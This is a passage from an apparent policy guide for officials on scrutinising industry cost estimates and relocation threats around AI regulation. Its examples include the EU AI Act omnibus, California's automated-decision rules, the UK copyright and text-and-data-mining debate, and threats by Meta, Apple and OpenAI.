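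The small sample is a bigger problem. With no more than 44 respondents, the exact percentages the Commission published are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The estimate therefore rests on nine or 18 companies' guesses about a situation none of them had experienced. Officials then applied this percentage to the 2021 cost estimate, which assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk. The old dispute about that share therefore also affects the new savings estimate.

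Counting a delay as an annual saving for three years is also odd. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply by December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, even if the standards were still missing. Any saving after those dates depends on the standards arriving in time, and companies would have benefited from the standards even without the omnibus. The Commission acknowledged that a delay could postpone the protection of people's rights but did not put a value on that.

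The largest AI saving comes from easing the duty to train staff, which EU lawmakers added after the original impact assessment. In the survey, 36% of the companies put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and some put it much higher. Officials reduced these figures to an average of €1,000 because the survey had too many large companies and because many firms train their staff anyway. Both adjustments are sensible, but the document doesn't explain why the result should be €1,000 rather than €300 or €2,000. At €300, the annual saving would fall by more than €150 million.

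The third calculation contains an error that anyone could have caught in a minute by repeating it, though the amount of money involved is tiny. The document starts with 38,000 companies just above the small-business limit and assumes that 41% of them use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that 10% of those make high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million.

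The smallest saving may be the most useful to check. Registering an exempted system would cost a company about €100. Ending registration would save that money but make it harder for outsiders to see which companies had decided that their own systems were not high-risk. An official who knows the size of the saving can weigh it against the loss of that information.

### California's rules on automated decisions

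In 2024, California's privacy agency published an estimate of the costs and benefits of draft rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making, which includes software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The agency put the first-year cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion, including about $830 million for the rules on automated decisions. It expected the benefits to come largely from less cybercrime and to grow from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66 billion in 2036.

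The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned a critique from Capitol Matrix Consulting, which argued that the agency had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits. The Chamber had an obvious interest in that result, but the benefits deserved scrutiny regardless of who paid for the critique. The agency's forecast of benefits grows more than fortyfold in nine years, so it depends heavily on assumptions about growth. Reducing cybercrime is also a reason to require security audits, but it does little to justify rules on hiring software.

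In May 2025 the agency's board narrowed the draft so that the rules on automated decisions would apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions about people. The board also dropped provisions on targeted advertising and on using personal data to train such systems. The agency's staff then estimated that the rules on automated decisions would cost $143 million in the first year, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The board adopted the final rules that July, and businesses must follow those on automated decisions from January 2027.

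The cost fell by 83% while the number of businesses fell by 90%, so the average cost for each remaining business went up. Nearly all of the saving came from covering fewer businesses rather than from making compliance cheaper. The two estimates describe different rules, so the lower one does not show that the first was wrong or that the Chamber's consultants were right. The $143 million also excludes the loss to Californians whom the narrower rules no longer protect.

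### How past forecasts turned out

Economists have compared cost forecasts with what companies later spent, although mostly for rules on pollution and workplace safety. The best-known study is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, who examined 28 rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

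The researchers also looked at unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution or protecting one worker. For ordinary rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of unit costs were often accurate, and when they were wrong, they were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs came out lower mainly because the rules led to smaller changes than regulators had expected. Some firms had already cut their pollution before the rule, and others never fully complied. In such cases, the lower cost probably came with smaller benefits than expected. The lower totals therefore don't prove that regulation costs less than anyone expects, although people often cite them as proof.

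Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that let companies choose how to comply, such as tradable pollution permits. New technology was one important reason. Before the US began trading sulphur dioxide permits in the 1990s, some industry forecasts put the price as high as $1,500 a ton. For most of that decade the permits sold for less than $200, partly because low-sulphur coal had become cheaper to transport.

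Later reviews made the pattern less clear. In 2005 the White House budget office looked at 47 American rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. Harrington examined 61 rules the following year and found no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs. These samples are not random either, because they include only rules that somebody later studied.

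An official can't turn these results into a standard discount for AI companies' estimates. The studies mostly tested regulators' forecasts, and regulators had often adjusted the industry's figures before they published their own. AI companies' compliance costs are also mainly for staff time and legal advice, while a factory may have to buy filters. Staff costs could fall sharply if AI models draft most of the documents, but legal costs could rise if courts interpret a vague duty broadly.

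The finding about quantities probably applies better. In both the AI Act dispute and the Californian case, the total cost depended much more on how many systems or businesses the rules covered than on the cost for each one. Officials can already collect better data on this, because the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They could ask a sample of developers for timesheets from before and after that date, and count how many were already doing the work before it.

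## Checking claims that investment or products will leave

Companies that oppose a rule often argue that it will also harm the country by driving business elsewhere. These claims can be harder to check than compliance costs, partly because people combine several into one. "Britain will lose out on AI" could mean that a company will leave, make its next investment in another country, train its models abroad, or keep a product from British users. Officials need different records to check each claim, and some of those records take years to appear.

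| Claim | Records that would confirm it | Rough waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A company leaves | Company register, payroll and tax records, published accounts | One to two years |
| New investment goes elsewhere | Planning applications, requests for grid connections, funding rounds | Two to five years |
| Model training happens elsewhere | Data-centre and cloud-computing bills, or documents from a court case | Until the company trains its next model |
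| A product is withheld or delayed | Launch notices, app stores, licence terms | Days to see that it is missing, but a year or more to tell a delay from a withdrawal |

A company can move its headquarters and still keep much of its work where it was. In May 2020 Elon Musk said that Tesla would move its headquarters out of California because a county health officer was keeping its factory there closed during the pandemic. Tesla did move its headquarters to Texas in December 2021, but it kept its large Californian car factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

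The official should also ask whether the company would escape the rule by doing what it threatens. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so a developer can avoid it by training abroad while keeping its London office and British customers. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them. A developer that moved from Paris to Boston would still have to comply unless it also stopped selling in the EU. Under the AI Act, a threat to withhold a product is therefore more believable than a threat to move the head office.

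In Britain, the claim about training is already largely true. The UK government's impact assessment of the copyright options, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that officials know of no frontier model training in UK data centres, although people in the UK help to develop such models. When the image library Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, it dropped its main copyright claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The case did not establish why Stability AI had trained its model elsewhere.

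### The $6.4 billion study

The best-known estimate of what Britain would lose is Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Google and Meta, commissioned it to show how a text and data mining (TDM) exception would affect investment.

Meta cited the study to a parliamentary inquiry. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) then reported that the UK would attract $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with an exception, and $1.9–3.2 billion overall without one. These figures aren't comparable, because the $6.4 billion covers all AI investment, while the lower figures cover only the part that depends on text and data mining. Comparing them suggests a loss of 50–70%, but the loss calculated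 from the study's own numbers is 17–38%.

| UK AI investment in 2025 | With an exception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on text and data mining | $4.3 billion | $1.9–3.2 billion |
| Other | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $6.4 billion | $4.0–5.3 billion |

Europe Economics reached these figures in four steps:

1. It took $320 billion as global AI investment in 2025. Stanford's AI Index gave $93.5 billion for 2021, which implies growth of 36% a year and about $235 billion in 2024.
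2. It assumed that 67.5% of this depends on text and data mining, the average answer in a survey.
3. It gave the UK a 2% share, which comes to $3.2 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in 2025.
4. It assumed that without an exception the $3.2 billion would either stay the same or fall by 40%, to $1.9 billion. The 40% also came from the survey.

In the milder scenario, nobody leaves and total UK AI investment still rises from about $4.7 billion to $5.3 billion. The $1.1 billion "loss" is growth that Europe Economics assumed would not happen. If investment that depends on text and data mining grew at half the global rate instead of staying flat, the loss would be about $0.6 billion.

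The global total is also doubtful. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned combined capital spending of $320 billion. Stanford's figure for 2021 measures private investment in AI companies, so if the study's $320 billion is the capital spending figure, its 36% growth rate compares two different things. The study also cites an OECD figure of $123 billion for venture capital investment in AI in 2024, about half its own estimate for that year, but does not use it in the calculation.

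Two of the inputs, the 67.5% share and the 40% fall, came from the survey. The polling company JL Partners questioned 500 "developers, investors, and others working in the UK AI ecosystem", according to CCIA's press release *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025). The release leaves out how JL Partners found these people, when it questioned them and whether it weighted the answers.

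The 40% fall comes from a survey in which JL Partners first told respondents that firms without legal protection would risk breaching copyright if they trained on publicly available data. It then asked what proportion of the tasks associated with an AI investment would "still be conducted in the UK", and the average answer was 59.6%. JL Partners therefore reminded respondents of the legal risk just before they answered. It also asked about tasks, but Europe Economics treated the answers as if they were about money. Respondents might also have meant that 40% of all AI work would leave the UK, in which case the study applied their answer too narrowly and understated the loss they expected.

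A bigger difficulty is that the question describes roughly the situation Britain was already in during 2025, when it had no commercial exception but the work was still there. Europe Economics replies that investors may have been expecting an exception, so a formal refusal would drive some of them away. That is possible, but the published questions do not cover expectations.

In the same survey, 66% of respondents said they would have to take projects abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not. This much-quoted figure counts someone who would move one small project the same as someone who would move everything. Only 25% expected to move "many" projects, and the survey did not ask how much the projects were worth.

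Europe Economics checked its result against two older studies of how copyright rulings affected cloud computing. The American study, scaled to the size of the British economy, implies $35–62 million of extra venture capital a year. Europe Economics multiplied this by 8.2 to account for growth since 2011, then by five on the assumption that venture capital is a fifth of all investment, to reach $1.4–2.5 billion. The same method turned $12 million a year, from CCIA's own study of France and Germany, into $575 million, about half the low end of Europe Economics' own estimate. These adjustments increased the original figures more than 40-fold, so the check mostly compares one set of assumptions with another.

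Since 2025 is over, an official can also compare the forecast with what happened. *UK AI growth beyond London*, by the law firm CMS, puts UK AI equity investment that year at a record £8.3 billion (about $11 billion), well above the forecast even with an exception. This makes the study's totals hard to rely on. It does not refute the study, because equity investment is a different measure, the government had not formally refused an exception, and investment might have been higher still with one. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* raises the same doubt about the forecast's starting point. It counted more than £15 billion of capital from 51 inward investment projects in 2024, some of it presumably for later years, while Europe Economics' method implies a total of about £3.5 billion for that year.

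The range grew slightly as people repeated it. CCIA's Matthew Sinclair told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the exception was worth "about 20% to 40%" of AI investment (*AI and copyright*, 2025, transcript). The chair asked several times what this was a percentage of before Sinclair gave a figure of £1–2 billion a year. That total includes the study's estimates for scientific research, law, finance and pharmaceuticals. The AI part is £0.8–1.8 billion.

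The Lords committee mainly objected that the study counts only investment and leaves out how an exception would affect the creative industries. In *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), CCIA answered a similar criticism from Oliver & Ohlbaum, a consultancy working for publishers, by arguing that the study was meant to estimate one effect, which the government could combine with others. This defence is reasonable, but it does not justify citing the result as if it settled the policy.

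CCIA is less convincing on causes other than copyright law. It points out that current investment already reflects Britain's energy costs and other constraints, which is true of the $3.2 billion starting point. But the study also assumes that, with a copyright exception, the UK would keep up with global growth of 36% a year. Expensive electricity could prevent that regardless of copyright law.

More recent industry studies give much larger figures. Microsoft paid for Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain’s businesses*, which estimates that AI could add £510 billion to the UK economy by 2035 and that the wrong rules could reduce that gain by up to £220 billion. CCIA Europe and Google paid for Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM equation* (2026), which claims that €600 billion of Europe's potential gains from AI depend on text and data mining. Public First modelled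 the use of AI across the whole economy, and Implement modelled the wider gains from AI, so officials should not add these figures to estimates of relocation.

### Copyright compared with capital, energy and skills

The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre (Creative PEC), a publicly funded research centre, told the Lords committee that there is little evidence that copyright is the main reason AI companies base themselves elsewhere. In its *Response to the Communication and Digital Committee’s AI and Copyright Inquiry* (Hopkins, Hay and colleagues, 2026), it asks the government to compare copyright with access to capital, talent and computing power, and to study countries with more permissive laws, such as Japan. The centre is also an interested party, because it exists to support the growth of the creative industries and recommends against a copyright exception with an opt-out.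 Its claim also leaves open how much copyright affects where companies locate.

Antony Walker of techUK, the technology trade body, told the same committee that copyright was "of pretty equal relevance" to computing power, energy prices, capital and skills. He gave no data for this. He added that energy costs matter less for small models and for refining existing ones, which suggests that the relative importance of these factors depends on the activity. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition called copyright a "ceiling to our ambition" and argued that money and researchers cannot help a start-up that lacks data to train on.

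Ali's argument differs from Walker's, and a survey that ranks barriers would not test it. Suppose that nine companies build software on existing models and a tenth wants to train a large model from scratch. All ten may name funding as their biggest problem, but copyright could still stop the tenth from training in Britain. An official should therefore rank the barriers separately for each activity. The government's assessment accepts that current law effectively prohibits large-scale training in the UK. There is much less evidence that copyright holds back companies that build on existing models.

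The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that companies in the government's AI sector study mentioned finance and talent as barriers more often than regulatory clarity.

A survey of start-ups produced a similar result. The government's impact assessment reported that around one in three UK AI start-ups were considering relocating, citing Tech Nation, which runs programmes for growing companies. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) describes its respondents as "a select group of 100 UK AI leaders", a third of whom were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. They were not a random sample of the UK's nearly 6,000 AI firms, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Considering a move also doesn't commit a company to it, and a company that moves its headquarters may leave its engineers where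 they are.

According to the UK government, the main reasons for considering a move were better funding and access to a larger market, each cited by more than 25%, while just over 10% cited the regulatory environment. If these are percentages of the companies considering a move, just over 10% could be as few as four companies, and regulation covers much more than copyright. ITPro's *UK's AI sector booms* attributed the relocation plans to a lack of capital and talent, which Tech Nation's respondents called the biggest barriers to growth. Tech Nation helps founders find both, so it has its own reason to emphasise them.

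International comparisons are another way to check these claims. The EU has a commercial copyright exception with an opt-out and the UK does not, yet Tech Nation values the UK's AI companies at $230 billion, more than those of Germany and France combined. The chip designer Arm accounts for $118 billion of that, but even without listed companies the British sector is over 55% larger than its nearest European rival. Britain may have built this lead before copyright mattered to AI, so a better test would compare growth before and after the EU exception came into force.

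Britain's share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group whose figures appear in the government's assessment. British copyright law did not become stricter over that period. It may have mattered more once developers started training on much of the internet, but so did the cost of chips and electricity, which the assessment also mentions.

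### How the government's assessment handled the claims

The impact assessment of March 2026 did not put a monetary value on any of the options. It cited the Europe Economics study only for the general claim that keeping current law would limit future investment, and did not use its figures. When it quoted the survey's finding that 83% of respondents expected transparency rules to delay AI services, it added that CCIA's members largely support an exception. That was a sensible way to use weak evidence, but the assessment was less careful with the Tech Nation survey, presenting answers from 100 selected leaders as a finding about a third of all start-ups.

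The assessment also distinguished between the data centres where models are trained and the people who develop them. Companies already do their frontier training abroad, so a stricter law could hardly drive it out of the UK. But developing frontier models in the UK, including designing them, added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024, and the assessment warned that some of this work could move if the UK required licences in all cases.

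Under that option, UK copyright law would also apply to models trained abroad and sold in Britain, so developers could avoid it only by withholding their models from the British market. An official could judge how likely this is by comparing the cost of the licences with what developers earn from British customers. A developer that earns £300 million a year in the UK would have little reason to leave if licences cost it £80 million, but a strong reason if they cost £400 million. The UK government acknowledged that it had little evidence on either licence costs or developers' UK earnings.

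The assessment instead relied on what developers had done in the EU. It noted that Meta had cancelled the release of a Llama model there in 2024, and that no developer had withdrawn a leading model in response to the EU's transparency rules. Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Meta withheld its model for reasons other than copyright. The lack of withdrawals is encouraging, but the transparency rules were not yet in full force. When the government published its assessment, they had applied to new models for only seven months, older models had until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission could not yet impose fines.

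### What happened after the warnings

**Products in Europe.** Meta's warning about Llama came true. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. It did release the text-only models there. Meta's complaint was about training on Europeans' data under privacy law, yet it still planned to release the multimodal models in the UK, which has almost the same privacy law. This suggests Meta was reacting more to how regulators might apply the law than to its wording. When Llama 4 appeared in April 2025, its licence still excluded companies based in the EU from the multimodal models, although Europeans could use other companies' products that contained them.

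In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European users because of the EU's Digital Markets Act. American iPhone owners got the features that October, and European ones about five months later. The law, or Apple's resistance to it, probably caused much of the delay. Macs provide an unusually good comparison, because the Act's obligations covered Apple's iPhone software but not its Mac software, and Mac owners in the EU could use the English version from October. The first version worked only in American English, but waiting for translations would probably have delayed the features on Macs too.

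Some products are withheld only briefly. Google left the EU out when it made its chatbot Bard available in 180 countries in May 2023, but launched it there in July after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. An official who counted Bard as withheld in June would have had to update that count a month later.

**OpenAI and the AI Act.** In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It was still serving European customers in 2026.

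Altman was not necessarily bluffing. He had objected that the draft might class OpenAI's largest models as high-risk, but the final Act gave general-purpose models a separate and mostly lighter set of duties, so the EU never tested whether OpenAI would have left under the draft. OpenAI was not solely responsible for the change, since France and Germany also pressed for lighter rules to protect their own developers.

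In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down and pay for outside audits. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by moving their offices out of the state. Anthropic, which would have faced the same duties, thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size rather than by how risky their use was.

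A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The warnings were milder this time. The industry group Chamber of Progress argued that the law would discourage entrepreneurs from building in California. Anthropic supported it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

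An official can learn little about SB 1047 from their decision to stay, because SB 1047 was much more burdensome. OpenAI may also have stayed because it promised California's attorney general in October 2025 that it would remain in the state, as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring. Chamber of Progress's warning concerned companies that do not exist yet, so to check it an official would have to compare the number of new AI companies in California with the number in other states over several years.

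### Why an unfulfilled threat may have worked

When a company threatens to leave and then stays, it may have been bluffing, or it may have got what it wanted. Canada's Online News Act, which required large platforms to pay for news, drew threats from both Meta and Google. Meta warned that it would block news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, did so in August 2023, and kept the block in place for at least two years. Google threatened to remove Canadian news from its search results, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google about C$172 million, so the threat probably worked and may have saved Google about C$72 million a year.

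An official who wants to know how often firms carry out their threats should count only cases in which the government went ahead with the original rule. Suppose ten companies threaten to leave over ten different proposals. The government drops four of the proposals and softens three. Of the three companies that face the original rule, one leaves. The rate is one in ten if the official counts every threat, but one in three among companies that faced the original rule. Even that may be too low, because ministers are more likely to give way when a threat is believable, which removes the most serious threats from the count.

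The official will need such a rate, drawn from past cases, as a starting point for judging the next threat. For each past threat, she should record what the proposed rule required at the time, what the final rule required, and what the company then did. A list of companies that stayed is almost useless without the first two, because some may have stayed only because the rule was weakened.

### A sequence for checking a relocation claim

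The official first decides which of the four claims the company is making, then looks for a comparison in which the rule differs but other things are roughly the same, such as Apple's phones and computers. If there is none, she can ask the company to score its candidate sites on power prices, grid connections, staff, funding, tax and the rule in question. She should then ask which site would have won without the rule. If the same site would have won, the rule did not cause the decision.

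Officials can compare a company's claim with what it tells investors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose important risks to investors and can be sued for misleading them. If a company tells a minister that a rule threatens its whole British business but tells investors nothing, officials have reason to ask why, though the business may be too small for investors to care about. A risk listed in a filing is also not necessarily a plan. In February 2022, Meta said in its annual report that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe without a new agreement on data transfers. Within days it denied that it was threatening to leave, and the EU and the US completed an agreement in 2023.

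Decisions about where to build are harder to fake than statements, but the official has to match them to the right claim. In September 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend $30 billion in the UK by 2028, half of it on capital such as data centres, although the UK had no commercial exception. This is evidence against the broad claim that investment will not come without one. It does not contradict techUK's (2026) narrower warning that if training takes place overseas, the UK will need and build less computing power. Data centres also run finished models for customers, so the official would need to know how much of the planned capacity is for training. She should also check for construction contracts and grid connections, because a company may not carry out the plans it announces.

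**Officials can ask for dated commitments**, because a claim that "investment is at risk" can never turn out to be false. The company would name the product or site, the clause it objects to, and what it will do by what date if the clause stays or goes. For example, a developer might write that it will release its next model in Britain within 30 days of the American launch if the government drops a particular duty, which anyone could check later. If the company will not commit to anything even if it gets the change it wants, ministers should not count the investment as a benefit of the change.

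Governments need to estimate the net effect on the country, which can be much smaller than the investment a company says it will move. Suppose a data centre would cost £1 billion, including £600 million for imported chips. If the company builds it abroad, British suppliers lose up to £400 million of orders, but many of their builders and electricians will find other work. The net loss might be £100 million, plus whatever British users lose if their services become slower or more expensive.

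The official then needs to estimate what it would cost to keep the investment. CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) advises that any assessment should explain which effects it covers and which it tries to quantify. CCIA cites the paper as evidence that it has not ignored licensing. The government's assessment counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 by content companies with British parents, all with American AI developers, so the fees brought money into the country. CCIA argues that a British exception would not reduce such income, because developers can already train abroad without a licence. This may be right while American courts allow such training, but if they began to require licences, a British exception could cost rights holders much more. If keeping the £100 million benefit required an exception that cost them £130 million in foreign fees, the country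 would lose by keeping the data centre. If British developers would have paid the £130 million, the loss would mostly be a transfer between British industries, and ministers would have to decide which should have the money.

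## Obtaining estimates that do not depend on the advocates

When a decision depends on a number that only interested parties have supplied, an official has six main options for finding another source. They are listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | What it can settle | What it takes | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a commissioned study | Whether the published result follows from the data | Days, plus the questionnaire and the data | The sponsor's choice of whom to ask |
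| Use official statistics | How common something is across the economy | Days, if statisticians already ask the question | Businesses' own answers |
| Run a government survey | How common something is in a group that official statistics miss | Months, and a list of the group to sample from | Businesses' own answers |
| Commission a model | Which assumptions change the result | Months, and a contractor's fee | Inputs that often come from industry |
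| Compel disclosure | Facts in a company's records | A legal power, and staff who can read the answers | How well the company keeps records |
| Give an outside evaluator access | What an AI model can do, or what has happened inside a company | The company's consent or a legal power, and rare expertise | The terms of access |

An expensive estimate can still depend on the advocates. A ministry can wait six months and pay a large fee for an economic model that takes its main input from a trade body's survey. Officials should therefore start with the cheap options and stop once the remaining uncertainty could no longer change the decision.

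### Auditing a commissioned survey

In its 2026 impact assessment on copyright, the UK government cited two surveys of creators that seem to contradict each other. A musicians' society reported that 99% of the creators surveyed said AI developers had scraped their work (copied it automatically from the web) without consent. A collecting society, which gathers artists' royalties, found that only 22% of respondents had identified any use of their work in AI training, while 63% were unsure.

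Both results could be accurate. The surveys covered different people, and a creator can believe that a developer copied her work without being able to identify a case. If developers copied most of the public web, nearly all creators with work online would be right to say their work was copied, but few could prove it. The government used the 99% as evidence that developers train on unlicensed work and the 22% as evidence that creators cannot tell when this happens. The second use is more reliable because creators can accurately report their own uncertainty.

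Neither survey measures how much work developers have copied. If the remaining 15% of artists said no, and everyone who gave a definite answer was right, the share whose work was copied could be anywhere from 22% to 85%. A larger sample would not narrow that range, because many artists don't know whether their work was copied. An official could pick 1,000 works at random and search for them in the public datasets that some developers have used. This would give a minimum for how many of those works were copied, because it would miss any copying into private datasets.

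She should also ask the sponsor how many people it invited. Suppose a society writes to 10,000 members, 1,000 reply, and 990 of them report copying. The society can truthfully say that 99% of respondents reported copying, but they make up only 9.9% of the members it invited. The 9,000 who didn't reply may have had the same experience, or may have ignored the survey because they had nothing to report.

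The Intellectual Property Office asked respondents to its copyright consultation to include their methods and data where possible. For a survey, the most useful items are the full questionnaire in its original order, how the polling company recruited participants, and how many people answered each question. The order matters because an early question can influence the answer to a later one, as in the CCIA survey, which reminded people of the legal risk first.

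### Using official statistics as a check

The second pair of surveys concerns businesses that use AI. In research for Microsoft, Public First found that 39% of firms already using text and data mining cited legal risks as a barrier to adopting more AI. The Office for National Statistics, which surveys businesses across the economy, found that copyright-related legal risk was preventing or delaying AI adoption at about 1% of them.

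An official can explain most of this gap with figures from the government's assessment.

| | Microsoft-commissioned survey | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Who the percentage describes | Firms that already mine data | All businesses |
| What counts as the barrier | Any legal risk | Copyright-related legal risk |
| Reported figure | 39% | About 1% |
| As a share of all firms surveyed | At least 7% | About 1% |

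The 7% is the 39% recalculated as a share of all the firms in the Microsoft-commissioned survey. Only 19% of them mined data, and 39% of 19% is 7.4%. The true figure would be higher if some of the firms that don't mine data also worried about legal risks.

Adjusting for the difference in wording narrows the gap again. In the official survey, 3% of businesses called regulation a barrier to adopting AI, and 37% of those named copyright, which gives the figure of about 1%. If copyright also accounted for 37% of the legal worries in the Microsoft-commissioned survey, the 7.4% would fall to 2.7%. This estimate is rough because data miners probably worry about copyright more than other firms do. Still, the adjustments reduce a 39-fold difference to less than threefold, and the original difference could have arisen without dishonesty.

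The official figure could also be too low because it counts copyright only among firms that called regulation a barrier. A company whose lawyer had warned it about a copyright lawsuit might not think of that as regulation, and then it would not be counted. The figure also gives a hairdresser the same weight as a drug company. If the 1% includes many of the firms with the most to gain from AI, copyright could be holding back much more than 1% of the benefit.

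Government surveys disagree with each other too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that regulation prevented AI adoption at 28% of businesses, compared with 3% in the official statistics. When the department asked businesses to rate how significant each barrier was, regulation scored 72%. In another survey, on technology in general, 19% called regulation a barrier but 28% said it helped them. Officials could use these figures to make regulation look either harmful or harmless, so they should choose the question that fits the decision before looking at the answers.

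### Running a government survey

If no existing survey covers the right question, the government can run its own. By March 2026 the UK government had commissioned research on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing. It also planned to use its surveys of AI companies and AI users to find out how much copyright affects them. The current government may have different plans, since the consultation is now labelled as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government".

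A survey's sample size limits what it can show. Suppose copyright holds back 1% of businesses. A random sample of 1,500 would measure that share to within about half a percentage point, but only about 15 firms would report the problem, too few to study why. If a fifth of the firms mine data, the sample would include about 300 that do, enough to measure an answer like the 39% to within six points. To learn about a small group, such as developers who adapt existing models, officials need to sample it separately.

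Well-worded questions discourage exaggeration. A company can easily agree that copyright is a barrier, but if officials ask which AI project it cancelled in the past year and why, a company that is exaggerating has to invent an answer. Officials can also test the effect of their wording by giving half the firms a list of possible barriers and asking the other half an open question. If 15% choose copyright from the list but only 2% mention it unprompted, probably few firms see copyright as their main problem.

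Another difficulty is that companies with strong views are more likely to answer a voluntary survey. British ministers can make some surveys compulsory under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which also restricts the publication of an individual firm's answers. In the US, a federal agency normally needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, after public notice periods totalling at least 90 days. An agency with a four-month deadline will therefore seldom have time for such a survey.

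### Commissioning a model

A model's estimate depends on many assumptions, and officials should first identify the one that matters most. The UK government took an OECD estimate that AI adoption could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth, and calculated that this would be worth £55–140 billion in 2030. This sensitivity range shows how the result changes between a low and a high assumption, but not how likely the true figure is to fall within it.

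The government's forecast for the AI sector itself shows how much a range depends on the growth rates chosen for its ends. Officials started with the sector's £11.8 billion contribution to the economy in 2024 and assumed growth of 10% to 40% a year, roughly the rates at which earlier technologies grew, from railways to mobile phones. That gives about £20–90 billion in 2030. But the sector had grown by 79% a year from 2022 to 2024, almost twice the highest rate assumed. Growth that fast may well not last, but an official who saw only "£20–90 billion" would not know that the forecast excluded it.

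Companies and rights holders often quote a large total in support of one policy. The £55–140 billion is the estimated gain from AI adoption across the whole economy. A copyright rule would change only part of that, so its effect is:

> effect of the policy = total gain from AI × share of the gain that the policy changes

| Share of the gain that the policy changes | If AI adds £55 billion | If AI adds £140 billion |
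|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £55 million | £140 million |
| 1% | £550 million | £1.4 billion |
| 4% | £2.2 billion | £5.6 billion |
| 10% | £5.5 billion | £14 billion |

The 4% row is a rough guess based on the official statistics. About 25% of British businesses use AI, and copyright risk holds back about 1%. If all of that 1% adopted AI and gained as much as the average user, the number of users and the total gain would rise by 4%. The true share could easily be much lower, since some of these firms already use AI, or higher if they are unusually productive.

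In the table, changing the total alters the result by a factor of 2.5, while changing the policy's share alters it by a factor of 100. An official therefore needs evidence about the share, and would learn little by paying for a better forecast of the total. The government had almost no evidence about the share. It argued correctly that even a small change in adoption could have a significant effect, but this is equally true of a policy that reduces adoption, and the assessment left open how much a copyright exception would increase it.

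Public First's study for Microsoft makes a much stronger assumption, that the wrong rules could cost up to 43% of the gain (£220 billion of £510 billion). Officials should ask what evidence supports that percentage before they discuss the amounts in pounds.

An outside modeller's estimate may not fit the policy being considered. For its 2022 proposal on who should pay when AI causes harm, the European Commission estimated benefits to AI businesses of €500 million to €1.1 billion. It relied on a Deloitte study of six uses of AI, including robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Deloitte had estimated that certain legal changes would increase the affected cross-border trade by 5–7%. Officials applied the 5% figure to every affected sector, although some of the changes Deloitte studied made companies liable without proof of fault and the Commission's preferred option did not.

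In *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised officials for using an economic study that had not modelled the options in their report. The Board also wanted them to justify their claim that the benefits to businesses would exceed the costs, because businesses seemed to disagree. It gave a positive opinion with reservations.

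Contractors also have other clients. Deloitte advises companies that sell and use AI, and a smaller consultancy that models the effects of an AI rule for a ministry this year may hope to work for a developer next year. These interests don't necessarily bias their models, but officials can reduce the risk by asking for a list of recent clients, fixing the fee in advance and publishing the calculations.

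Even a contractor with no conflict of interest may have to rely on industry's numbers. The CEPS cost study was independent of the companies opposed to the AI Act, yet it took its main estimates for quality management from one expert at Philips. A ministry that commissions a second model may find that both models use figures from the same interview. The contract should require a table giving the origin of each important input, and a second set of results that leaves out inputs from interested parties. If the preferred policy differs between the two sets of results, officials know which inputs to check.

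### What scrutiny bodies said about AI assessments

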